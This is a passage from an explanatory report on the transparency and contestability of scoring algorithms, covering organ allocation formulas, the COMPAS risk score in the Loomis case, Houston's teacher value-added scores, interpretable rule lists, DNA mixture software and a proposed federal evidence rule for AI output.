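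The adopted system gains about a quarter of what the first strategy would have gained. Most of the other 25,600 years were lost for reasons other than simplicity. Keeping kidneys local accounts for about 8,200 of them. Age matching would have gained about 5,700 years more than the adopted system and was at least as easy to explain, but the committee rejected it for legal reasons. Most of the rest was lost by preserving older people's chance of a transplant. A 17-variable formula limited to the same fifth of kidneys would probably have gained little more than EPTS does, because the two c-statistics are close, though LYFT also estimated survival on dialysis, which EPTS does not.

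It is unclear whether the 2012 plan gained less than the mixed LYFT plan of 2008, for which OPTN had projected just over 3,000 years, because the two figures come from different simulations and may not count the same thing. The large losses in the table are measured against strategies that put years of life first, which the public had objected to in Dallas.

### What public participation could and could not do

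Robinson thinks the process worked fairly well. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he says nobody got exactly what they wanted, but people reached a compromise they could live with until someone improves it. He also warns that a score can act as a "moral anesthetic". Telling a patient that another patient had a higher score sounds neutral, even though someone chose how much a year of life should count against a year of waiting. Medical facts can't determine that weighting, because many more people would benefit from each kidney than can have it.

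His account suggests that publishing the formula was not enough to let the public take part. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that even after Robinson had read the literature and policy documents, a few minutes with an insider changed his view of the system. The forecast of who would gain and lose gave ordinary people something to argue about, because they didn't need to understand a survival model to see that transplants for people over 50 would fall by half.

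Robinson found that the ten-year debate also hardly touched on where patients lived, although this affected their chances of a transplant more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. In 2017 a New York woman who needed a lung sued because organs from nearby New Jersey could go to patients further away. The network abandoned its old zones for lungs within days, and later did the same for kidneys. A simpler score would not have revealed this problem, because the zone boundaries caused it rather than the formula.

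### Back towards a single score

Researchers still use LYFT to measure results. MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* (2025) reports an estimate that the present system gives each recipient an extra 9.29 years of life. The underlying figures need regular updating because the mix of patients changes. According to *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, people aged 55 or over made up 33% of candidates in 1999 and 55% in 2021.

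OPTN has been working on a plan that would again rank everyone by one number. Under continuous distribution, each patient would get points for several factors, such as medical urgency and tissue match, and the total would replace the current groups. This would remove hard boundaries like the one between 19% and 21%. The weights would be public, so people could see how much each factor counted.

*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) describes a program for comparing those weights that simulates a year of allocation in about 15 seconds, where the old program took more than six hours. Its developers used it to compare thousands of possible policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results. The committee can now see the consequences of its choices far more quickly than it could in 2007, but it is unclear whether a patient could follow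 why the committee chose one set of weights over another.

One OPTN region's comment on *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), dated 19 March 2025, records an attendee saying that the plan closely resembled LYFT, which the community had already rejected. The region also asked whether small differences in the total score mean anything, and whether OPTN might need categories after all. Still, it called the plan promising and more equitable, and a patient on the waiting list begged OPTN to stop delaying it.

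The comparison with LYFT is only partly fair. Continuous distribution combines factors and need not give any weight to years of life gained, so whether the complaint about older patients applies depends on weights that OPTN has not settled. The complaint about complexity applies more directly, because a patient's place would again depend on many factors added together.

The winter 2025 paper was a progress update that proposed no policy change. It was still the latest kidney entry on OPTN's list of projects in June 2026. In September 2024 the board had told the committee to deal first with kidneys that go unused and with out-of-sequence offers, where the agencies that recover organs skip down the ranked list to place a kidney quickly. A board group was still working on this in March 2026, when OPTN (2026) recorded that the board temporarily could not hold formal votes. Out-of-sequence offers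 weaken the case for any explainable ranking, because showing a patient exactly why she was third on the list explains little if the kidney went to someone in 300th place.

### A more complex score for British livers

The UK, by contrast, adopted a formula for livers that is close to LYFT in its pure form. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, introduced the formula, called the Transplant Benefit Score, in 2018. For each donated liver, a model with more than twenty inputs predicts how long each patient would survive with it and without it, and the patient with the largest difference generally gets the offer. But the score counts only survival over the next five years.

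Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 years with one, and a 62-year-old would live one year without and 15 with. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 14. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

Critics have argued that this disadvantages younger patients. Attia and colleagues (2024) applied the score to patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit and found that it ranked people over 60 well above people under 50 whose liver disease was just as severe. NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the score by arguing that fewer patients die while waiting. That is a real benefit, and a patient who will die soon without a liver has a strong claim to one, but this defence does not address the objection that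 a young patient who can wait longer has far more years to lose.

The American committee had faced this problem a decade earlier. When OPTN tested different time limits for LYFT, short ones favoured patients who would do badly without a transplant and long ones favoured patients with more life ahead of them. OPTN rejected a cut-off because kidney recipients live a long time. The British score has many inputs, so it is hard for a patient to check her own result, but the choice that matters most to a 30-year-old, to count nothing after the fifth year, can be explained in one sentence.

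## Secret scores for defendants and teachers: two US courts

The kidney and liver formulas were public, so patients could argue about them. In two American cases, people went to court over scores from a company that kept its formula secret. A man sentenced to prison in Wisconsin lost. Teachers in Houston had more success, although they never learned how the company had scored them. Both cases were about due process, the constitutional rule that limits how government may take away a person's life, liberty or property. Procedural due process requires notice of the reasons and a fair chance to answer them.

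### The COMPAS score in Eric Loomis's sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* in 2016. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

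The report warned that risk scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still used them to argue about the sentence. The judge told Loomis that his COMPAS assessment marked him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

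Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the answers. Loomis could see his scores, but neither he nor the judge could work out what had produced them. An expert for the defence testified that judges did not know whether the program compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis thought that being male raised his score directly, while the state thought the program compared each man with other men. The court never found out which was right, but held that using gender was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate.

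The court upheld the sentence without dissent. It accepted that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but thought Loomis had enough opportunity to check the information about him. His report listed 21 questions with the recorded answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts about him showed the scores were misleading.

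The court did restrict what judges may do with COMPAS. They may use it to find low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison, to set the terms of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must carry five warnings:

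- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and its users must keep adjusting it as populations change.
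- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to doubt the score, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low for the person in court. The restrictions are also hard to apply, because when a judge is choosing between probation and prison, deciding that someone can't live safely in the community is very close to deciding to imprison them.

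Two justices wrote separately about these difficulties. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and admitted that the court did not understand it. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, although Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

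### Houston's teacher scores

In 2011, Houston's school district began rating teachers by "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher contributes to students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. Judge Stephen Smith described the basic method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings.

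In an invented example, a teacher's students improve by three points less than average. With a standard error of 1.6, the teacher's index is −1.88 and the rating is "below", but with a standard error of 1.4, the index is −2.14 and the rating is "well below". (The real program had many more layers of calculation.) The teachers' expert testified that −2.01 and −1.99 did not differ meaningfully, but a teacher's job could depend on that difference. The district treated teachers at the bottom of the scale as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. Over three school years, it removed between 20% and 25% of them a year.

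A teacher could see a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to her, and the share of their teaching the district credited to her. She could not see the program or the test results of all the other students SAS had compared with hers. The district could not see the program either and did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

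The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but told teachers it would not recalculate an individual score. Doing so would mean paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, and could change every other teacher's result. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher could be sure of her own score only if all the others were right.

He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The laboratory had destroyed the samples. The controllers knew how the tests worked and could question the laboratory's director, but an appeals court held that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case, because drug tests are routine and experts still disagreed about whether value-added scores measured good teaching.

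The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to obtain SAS's trade secrets and put the company out of business. Smith agreed, but said that the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that people cannot properly challenge, the remedy is to drop the policy, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". This makes the deployer responsible for protecting those rights. A district that can't explain its vendor's score can go back to classroom observation, even if observation is less precise.

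Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims. The teachers had argued that the scores were so unreliable that using them was irrational, and Education Week (2017) reported that people who taught English-language learners or high-achieving students were at particular risk of low scores. But the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, and the teachers' own expert had conceded that the scores correlated with effectiveness as measured by standardised tests. The district could therefore use a crude measure as long as teachers could check that it had applied the measure correctly to them, a requirement that good validation results would not have met.

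The ruling let the procedural claim continue towards trial, but the two sides settled that October. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

### Why the teachers got further than Loomis

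Wisconsin and the Houston school district both said that the score was only one factor among several. The Wisconsin sentencing judge later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state supreme court believed him. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Judge Smith did not accept Houston's argument. The district had listed low scores among its reasons for not renewing contracts and had set targets for removing low scorers, so he doubted that a hearing officer could freely ignore the scores.

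Smith's way of testing the argument is better because it relies on records made before anyone sued. A judge can say, perhaps sincerely, that a score made no difference, but nobody can rerun the hearing without the score to check. If COMPAS made no difference, the state also had little reason to put it in the report.

The courts also had different ideas of a fair challenge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it enough that Loomis could check many of the facts on file and argue against the result, while Smith required that teachers be able to verify the calculation itself. The teachers might have lost under Wisconsin's standard, since they could see which students had counted towards their scores and could offer other evidence of good teaching. Loomis would have had a strong case under Smith's standard, at least if the score had affected his sentence.

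This gives a teacher better protection against losing a job than a defendant has against years in prison, partly because American judges have wide discretion in sentencing and the usual rules of evidence do not apply there. The Wisconsin decision also carries more weight, since the state's trial judges must follow their supreme court, while Smith was a magistrate judge whose opinion binds no other court.

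The Wisconsin ruling in effect limits the system's autonomy but leaves its formula secret. That can work if the people using the score have good information of their own and feel free to disagree with it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. But a judge who doesn't know what is in a score can't easily combine it with other facts. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score includes the seriousness of the crime may not consider it separately, and so may give it too little weight.

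### Secret is not the same as complicated

COMPAS would probably be a fairly readable model if Northpointe published it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote the company's own description of the violence score, which comes down to

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work problems + w₅ × history of breaking conditions

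Each w is a weight that the company keeps secret. With the weights and the rules for turning answers into the last three terms, Loomis's lawyer could have worked out the score with a calculator. EVAAS was secret and complicated, so publishing the code would have only partly helped the teachers. They would also have needed other students' test results, which a school district can't simply hand over. A company can publish every parameter of a large neural network without anyone being able to follow how it reaches an answer.

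Secrecy also makes it hard to check what a company says about its product. Rudin and her co-authors looked at people in Broward County, Florida, who had no earlier record and whose current arrest was their first. Such people should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the published formula is right, those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but the researchers found a curve. They concluded that the company's description was probably wrong, though only the company could confirm it.

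The shape of that curve affects a dispute about race. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. It also concluded that Black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this second conclusion depended on a mistaken assumption about how COMPAS uses age. Their own reconstruction lacks many of the questionnaire answers, so it can't settle the matter either, but anyone could have checked if the formula had been published.

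Even when a score is disclosed, complexity makes it more prone to data errors and harder to check. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, many of them typed in by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 9% for a score with nine entries. Most of these mistakes will barely change the result, but a defendant has to search a much longer form to find any that matter.

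### Three rules against 137 questions

Rudin thinks courts gain nothing by accepting these problems. When the data are well-prepared tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of convictions, a readable model can usually match a black box's accuracy. One likely reason is that many models fit the data about equally well (predictive multiplicity), and a simple one is probably among them, though finding it may take a lot of computing. She also argues that readable models help developers notice errors in the data, and that fixing those errors often improves accuracy more than a better algorithm would. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and cleaning up the data made a much larger difference.

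She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task. Either rule would have helped in Loomis's case. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) did as well as COMPAS. But the court was deciding whether COMPAS was constitutional, not whether Wisconsin should have chosen a simpler model.

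The best-known evidence comes from the Broward County data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It gives each list a penalty equal to its error rate plus a fixed charge for every rule, so a rule has to earn its place by making the list more accurate. The program can prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower penalty on the training data. One of its lists for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years reads:

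1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on test data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is well within the variation between test samples. Random forests and several other methods did not do significantly better.

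A defendant can use the list to contest a prediction. Suppose a 22-year-old's file shows two prior offences, so the second rule predicts another arrest. If one of the offences belongs to someone else with the same name, he can see from the list that correcting the error will change the prediction. Loomis could check his 12 arrests, but nobody could tell him whether changing the number to 11 would have lowered his score.

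Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions performed nearly as well as COMPAS. They also found that people recruited online, with little or no experience of criminal justice, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS after reading a short description of each defendant. COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders by then, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

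### What the accuracy figures leave out

These results show that a readable model can match a rather poor predictor. In a sample of the Broward data, 48% of people were arrested again, so always predicting no new arrest would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS and the rule list are each only about 14 percentage points more accurate than that. Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that his more complicated models never beat the one that used two facts, and he suspected that the data contained no more useful information. If so, the tie is weak evidence about tasks where the data contain more.

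Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with online participants and got similar results: people were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. The original participants had learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do, and had seen only a few highly relevant facts. The researchers then changed these conditions and found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, especially when participants got no feedback.

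Accuracy can also mislead. In one of those datasets, only 11% of people were arrested again for a violent crime, so a rule that predicts no violence from anyone is right 89% of the time, the same as COMPAS. That rule is useless to a court because it treats everyone alike. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked people by risk. In one dataset, when participants had 15 facts about each person, the half they rated riskier contained 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for an established checklist called the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression.

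This weakens the claim that untrained people predict as well as a statistical tool, but not Rudin's argument, because logistic regression is also readable. It is also a reason not to make a model as short as possible. The regression ranked people better when it had ten extra facts about them, such as employment and drug use, although its accuracy hardly changed. A court that compared only accuracy would have discarded those facts as useless.

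Accuracy also gives equal weight to the mistake of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble and the mistake of releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. This is one reason Angelino and colleagues warn against using their lists to make policy.

Rudin helped develop CORELS, so independent comparisons are useful. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of research on predicting reoffending, found that logistic regression performed similarly to more complex models such as random forests. Her general claim about data in tables is now weaker, because the newest foundation models beat readable models on most public benchmark datasets. It is unclear whether they would also do so on criminal records. If Farid is right about how little those records contain, the gain would be small.

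### A public score built on police records

Some American courts already use a readable score. The Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation developed, helps judges decide whom to release before trial, and its weights are public. It has nine factors:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is for a violent offence
- whether another charge was already pending
- earlier convictions for misdemeanours
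- earlier convictions for felonies
- earlier convictions for violent offences
- court dates missed in the past two years
- court dates missed before that
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

The score for the risk of a new arrest adds two points for being under 23, three for a pending charge and one for a misdemeanour conviction. A 21-year-old with both a pending charge and a misdemeanour conviction therefore has six points out of a possible 13. If a court had dismissed the pending charge before his arrest, correcting the file would reduce his score to three.

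A score that can be checked may still go unchecked. Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated the assessment in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in which an error in a transparent score led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail. A defendant has good reason to look for mistakes that raise his score but no reason to report mistakes that lower it, so the court has to check for those itself.

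A public score may also change little in practice. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues compared cases in which a judge saw the assessment with cases in which the judge did not. Seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did after release.

Critics' more basic objection to such scores is that publishing the weights does nothing about bias in the records. The CORELS lists leave out race, yet like COMPAS they wrongly predicted a new arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues say this is likely because Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 against 2.6.

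Those records depend on where police look as well as on what people do. Suppose two men each sell drugs 20 times. In one neighbourhood the police catch one sale in 20, and in the other they catch one in five. The first man then has one offence on his record and the second has four, so the third CORELS rule predicts a new arrest only for the second. If both men carry on as before, the second is also more likely to be arrested again, and a validation study will count the prediction as correct. A good test result doesn't rule out this problem, just as it didn't rule out the asthma error.

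The Public Safety Assessment mostly counts convictions instead of arrests, which removes cases that failed for lack of evidence. But courts can only convict people the police have caught. The second man could look up how many points his convictions added, but he would find nothing to correct because every entry is true. His complaint is about how the police patrol and whether a court should use their records this way, and he would need to take it to the people who chose the score.

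## Machine evidence in court: DNA software and the draft US rule on AI

A sentencing judge could consider Eric Loomis's COMPAS score partly because the usual rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. They do apply at trial, where a judge decides what the jury may hear. Lawmakers wrote those rules with human witnesses in mind, and courts are now working out how to handle conclusions from software that nobody in the courtroom can fully explain.

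### Why courts ask how someone reached a conclusion

A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she was standing, how dark it was and whether she already knew the defendant. Courts rely on this cross-examination to expose mistakes and lies. The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating someone else's statement to prove that it is true. The main reason is that the person who made the statement isn't there to be cross-examined, and a program can't be cross-examined either.

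Expert witnesses face an extra check because jurors can't easily tell whether, say, a chemist's method works. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other scientists accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance alone.

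An expert can defend a method by explaining why it should give the right answer, or by citing validation studies in which it did. For most of the twentieth century, experts usually offered some of both. With DNA software, courts have had to decide how far validation can make up for a missing explanation.

### What software can read in a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places in the genome where a short stretch of DNA repeats a different number of times in different people. At each place a person has two repeat counts, one from each parent, and a machine shows them as peaks on a chart. The chart is easy to read when the DNA comes from one person, but if three people have handled a gun, their peaks overlap. When there is very little DNA, some peaks can be missing and others can be only noise.

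Suppose a swab from a knife shows the numbers 12, 14 and 16 at one place. The victim owned the knife and has 12 and 14. The suspect has 14 and 16. In the population, 10% of copies are 12s, 20% are 14s and 10% are 16s. (All these figures are invented.)

An analyst can work out the older measure, the combined probability of inclusion, by hand. It is the share of people who have only numbers that appear in the mixture. Here it is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.16, so the suspect is one of the 16% of people whom the analyst cannot exclude. But the calculation does not use the victim's known profile or the heights of the peaks. The analyst also has to leave out any place where a peak may be missing, because someone with an unseen number might still have touched the knife. If most places are in doubt, the result is "inconclusive".

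Probabilistic genotyping software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the chart if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if an unknown person did. The victim accounts for the 12 and the 14, so the other person must have supplied the 16. That leaves three possible types, and the software estimates how well each explains the peak heights.

| Other person's numbers | Share of the population | Fit with the peak heights |
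|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 (the suspect's) | 4% | 0.8 |
| 12 and 16 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 16 and 16 | 1% | 0.1 |

likelihood ratio = 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 23

The chart is about 23 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The hand method's 16% corresponds to a ratio of about 6. The gap between the two methods grows quickly because laboratories multiply the ratios from separate places. Five places like this one would give about 9,500 by hand and about 6 million with the software. A ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour.

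The ratio is not the probability that the suspect touched the knife. If 1,000 other people could equally well have touched it, a ratio of 23 means the probability that the suspect did is only about 2%.

Nobody can fill in the last column of the table by hand for a real case. The two best-known commercial programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, model how DNA breaks down, how peak heights vary and how often peaks go missing, for several unknown people at once. They try a very large number of combinations chosen partly at random, so two runs on the same sample can give slightly different ratios.

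Simple methods also had serious failures, even though analysts could have shown every step of their arithmetic in court. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave 108 laboratories a mock bank robbery case. One sample was a deliberately difficult mixture of four people's DNA that looked as if it came from fewer, and 74 laboratories wrongly included someone as a possible contributor.

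The software has also freed people. Lydell Grant was serving a life sentence for a 2010 stabbing in Houston after several eyewitnesses picked him out. The laboratory could not tell whether the mixed DNA under the victim's fingernails included Grant's. In 2019, TrueAllele separated the victim's DNA from the other person's, and the other person's profile did not match Grant. A search of the FBI's database led to another man, who confessed, and Texas's highest criminal court declared Grant innocent in 2021. If courts had refused the software because people cannot follow it, Grant would have been left with the laboratory's inconclusive result, which could be explained, and would probably still be in prison.

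With DNA, the simple method discards information in the sample that can help either side, whereas a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS.

DNA software is also unusually easy to validate. A laboratory can mix the DNA of known volunteers and check the program's answers. A verdict does not change whose DNA was in a sample, so this avoids the problem with the pneumonia records. But the test mixtures have to resemble the sample in the case. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded in 2016 that the evidence supported these programs for mixtures of up to three people, provided the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It also noted that the developers had carried out most of the studies.

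### Access to the source code

New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, defence lawyers could not get expert access to the code. Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered access in one case in 2016.

*The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that the review found an undisclosed function in the program that sometimes dropped data from the calculation. The researchers found that it affected 104 of the 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. It also tended to make people whose DNA was absent look more like contributors. The laboratory defended its work, but by 2017 it had moved to STRmix for new cases.

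Validation alone would not have protected a defendant here, because an error rate describes the version tested, and the laboratory had not told its oversight bodies about important changes to the method. A defendant needs a locked program, or at least a record of every change, to rely on a validation study or challenge it.

The New York review influenced *State v. Pickett*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2021. Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Prosecutors had TrueAllele results linking him to items police had recovered, and his lawyers asked for the source code before the judge decided whether to admit the results. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered only a supervised, read-only inspection with handwritten notes. It also argued that a review was pointless because reading about 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight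 and a half years.

The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts study it without making it public. The judges accepted that TrueAllele had been through many validation studies, but thought independent experts must be able to check that the code carries out the science the company describes. Errors in other programs supported this concern. The developers of STRmix, for example, had acknowledged a coding fault that affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia.

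New York's highest court was more willing to rely on validation. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022) it upheld the use of TrueAllele although the defence had not seen the source code. The defendant argued that the code was a witness he had a right to confront. The judges rejected this because his lawyers had been able to cross-examine the program's creator.

*Pickett* sets the better standard. A protective order places little burden on the company, and the New York review shows that an expert can find a serious problem without spending eight years on it. Still, a defendant who gets the code cannot check TrueAllele himself. His lawyer has to find and pay an expert, whereas the claimant in the benefits office needed only a bank statement. Many defendants depend on public defenders with small budgets.

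### When two programs give different answers

Garrett Phillips, aged 12, was killed in Potsdam, New York, in 2011, and prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former boyfriend of the boy's mother. Analysis with the DNA program TrueAllele showed no statistical support for a match between Hillary and DNA from under the boy's fingernails. Prosecutors then used another program, STRmix, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that ran the DNA tests had not validated the program on its own procedures. Hillary was acquitted in 2016.

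In 2023 William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, described another case, a federal prosecution in which two programs had analysed the same sample. Both results supported the view that the defendant had not contributed DNA to it. STRmix put the likelihood ratio at 24, and TrueAllele put it at between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population it used for comparison. A juror with strong evidence from other sources might convict despite a ratio of 24, but would find that much harder with a ratio in the millions.

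Thompson went through the results one DNA location at a time and traced the gap to small differences in the modelling, such as how tall a peak had to be before the program counted it. None of these choices was plainly wrong. A jury can understand this example of predictive multiplicity, and the defence can use it without proving that either program has a bug.

Disagreements like these are a reason to limit which samples laboratories analyze with the software. If two validated programs differ by a factor of 50,000 on a tiny sample, the laboratory can report that the sample is too poor to give a reliable number. It would still use the more capable tool on mixtures that tests have shown it can handle, and would lose only results that nobody could defend.

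### An AI-enhanced video in Washington State

Joshua Puloka was charged with murder after a shooting outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the shooting on a phone, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the trial judge applied the *Frye* test and refused to admit the sharpened video.

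The enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. A blurred hand that filled 100 by 100 pixels in the recording would fill 400 by 400 in the enhanced version, or 160,000 pixels instead of 10,000. The software filled in the extra pixels using patterns it had learned from other footage. It could turn a grey smear into a sharp edge, and nobody could tell whether that edge had existed in the scene that was filmed.

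The prosecution's expert testified that forensic video analysts accept simpler ways of enlarging a picture. The simplest, called nearest neighbour, copies each pixel into a block, which here would be four pixels by four. Others, such as bicubic interpolation, set each new pixel to a weighted average of the pixels around it. The result looks blocky or soft, but another analyst can apply the same formula and get the same picture, and the jury won't think the recording is sharper than it is.

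The judge found that the forensic video community did not accept the AI method, and he worried that the enhanced version would confuse the jury and lead to a long side dispute about how the software worked. Excluding it hurt Puloka less than refusing TrueAllele would have hurt Grant, because the jury could still watch the original video and the software had added detail that the phone never recorded. DNA software, by contrast, uses peak heights that are on the chart but that analysts ignore when they work by hand.

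Validating the software might one day make enhanced video admissible. Researchers could film staged events with a good camera, blur the footage, enhance it and count how often the software moved a hand or added an object that wasn't there. Because there was neither such an error rate nor an explanation of where each detail came from, the video could not be admitted on either ground.

### A federal rule for output without an expert

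In all these cases, somebody with relevant training testified or could have. The situation is harder when a police officer types a question into a program and repeats the answer in court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, noted that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when software output is presented without a human expert. A party could then avoid Rule 702's reliability test by not calling an expert.

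The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Under the June 2025 wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same conclusion. That version exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments"; the draft that the judiciary published for comment in August 2025 changed "basic" to "simple". The committee had voted 8–1 for publication, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

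Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, described the response in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (May 2026). Of 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" covered far too much, since it could include emails and faxes.

Others found the exemption for simple instruments vague. It would clearly cover a thermometer, but it is harder to say whether it would cover a breathalyser, which looks just as simple. In 2008, New Jersey's supreme court ordered changes to the programming of one widely used breathalyser after the state's courts had experts review its source code. An exemption based on how simple a device seems would have made such programming faults harder to find.

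The committee rewrote the rule for its meeting in May 2026. Both versions use the same four conditions, but they differ in other ways.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | AI-produced evidence offered without an expert |
| Leaves out | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
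| Expert needed to show reliability | Not in every case | Ordinarily, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the explanatory note | Required by the rule |

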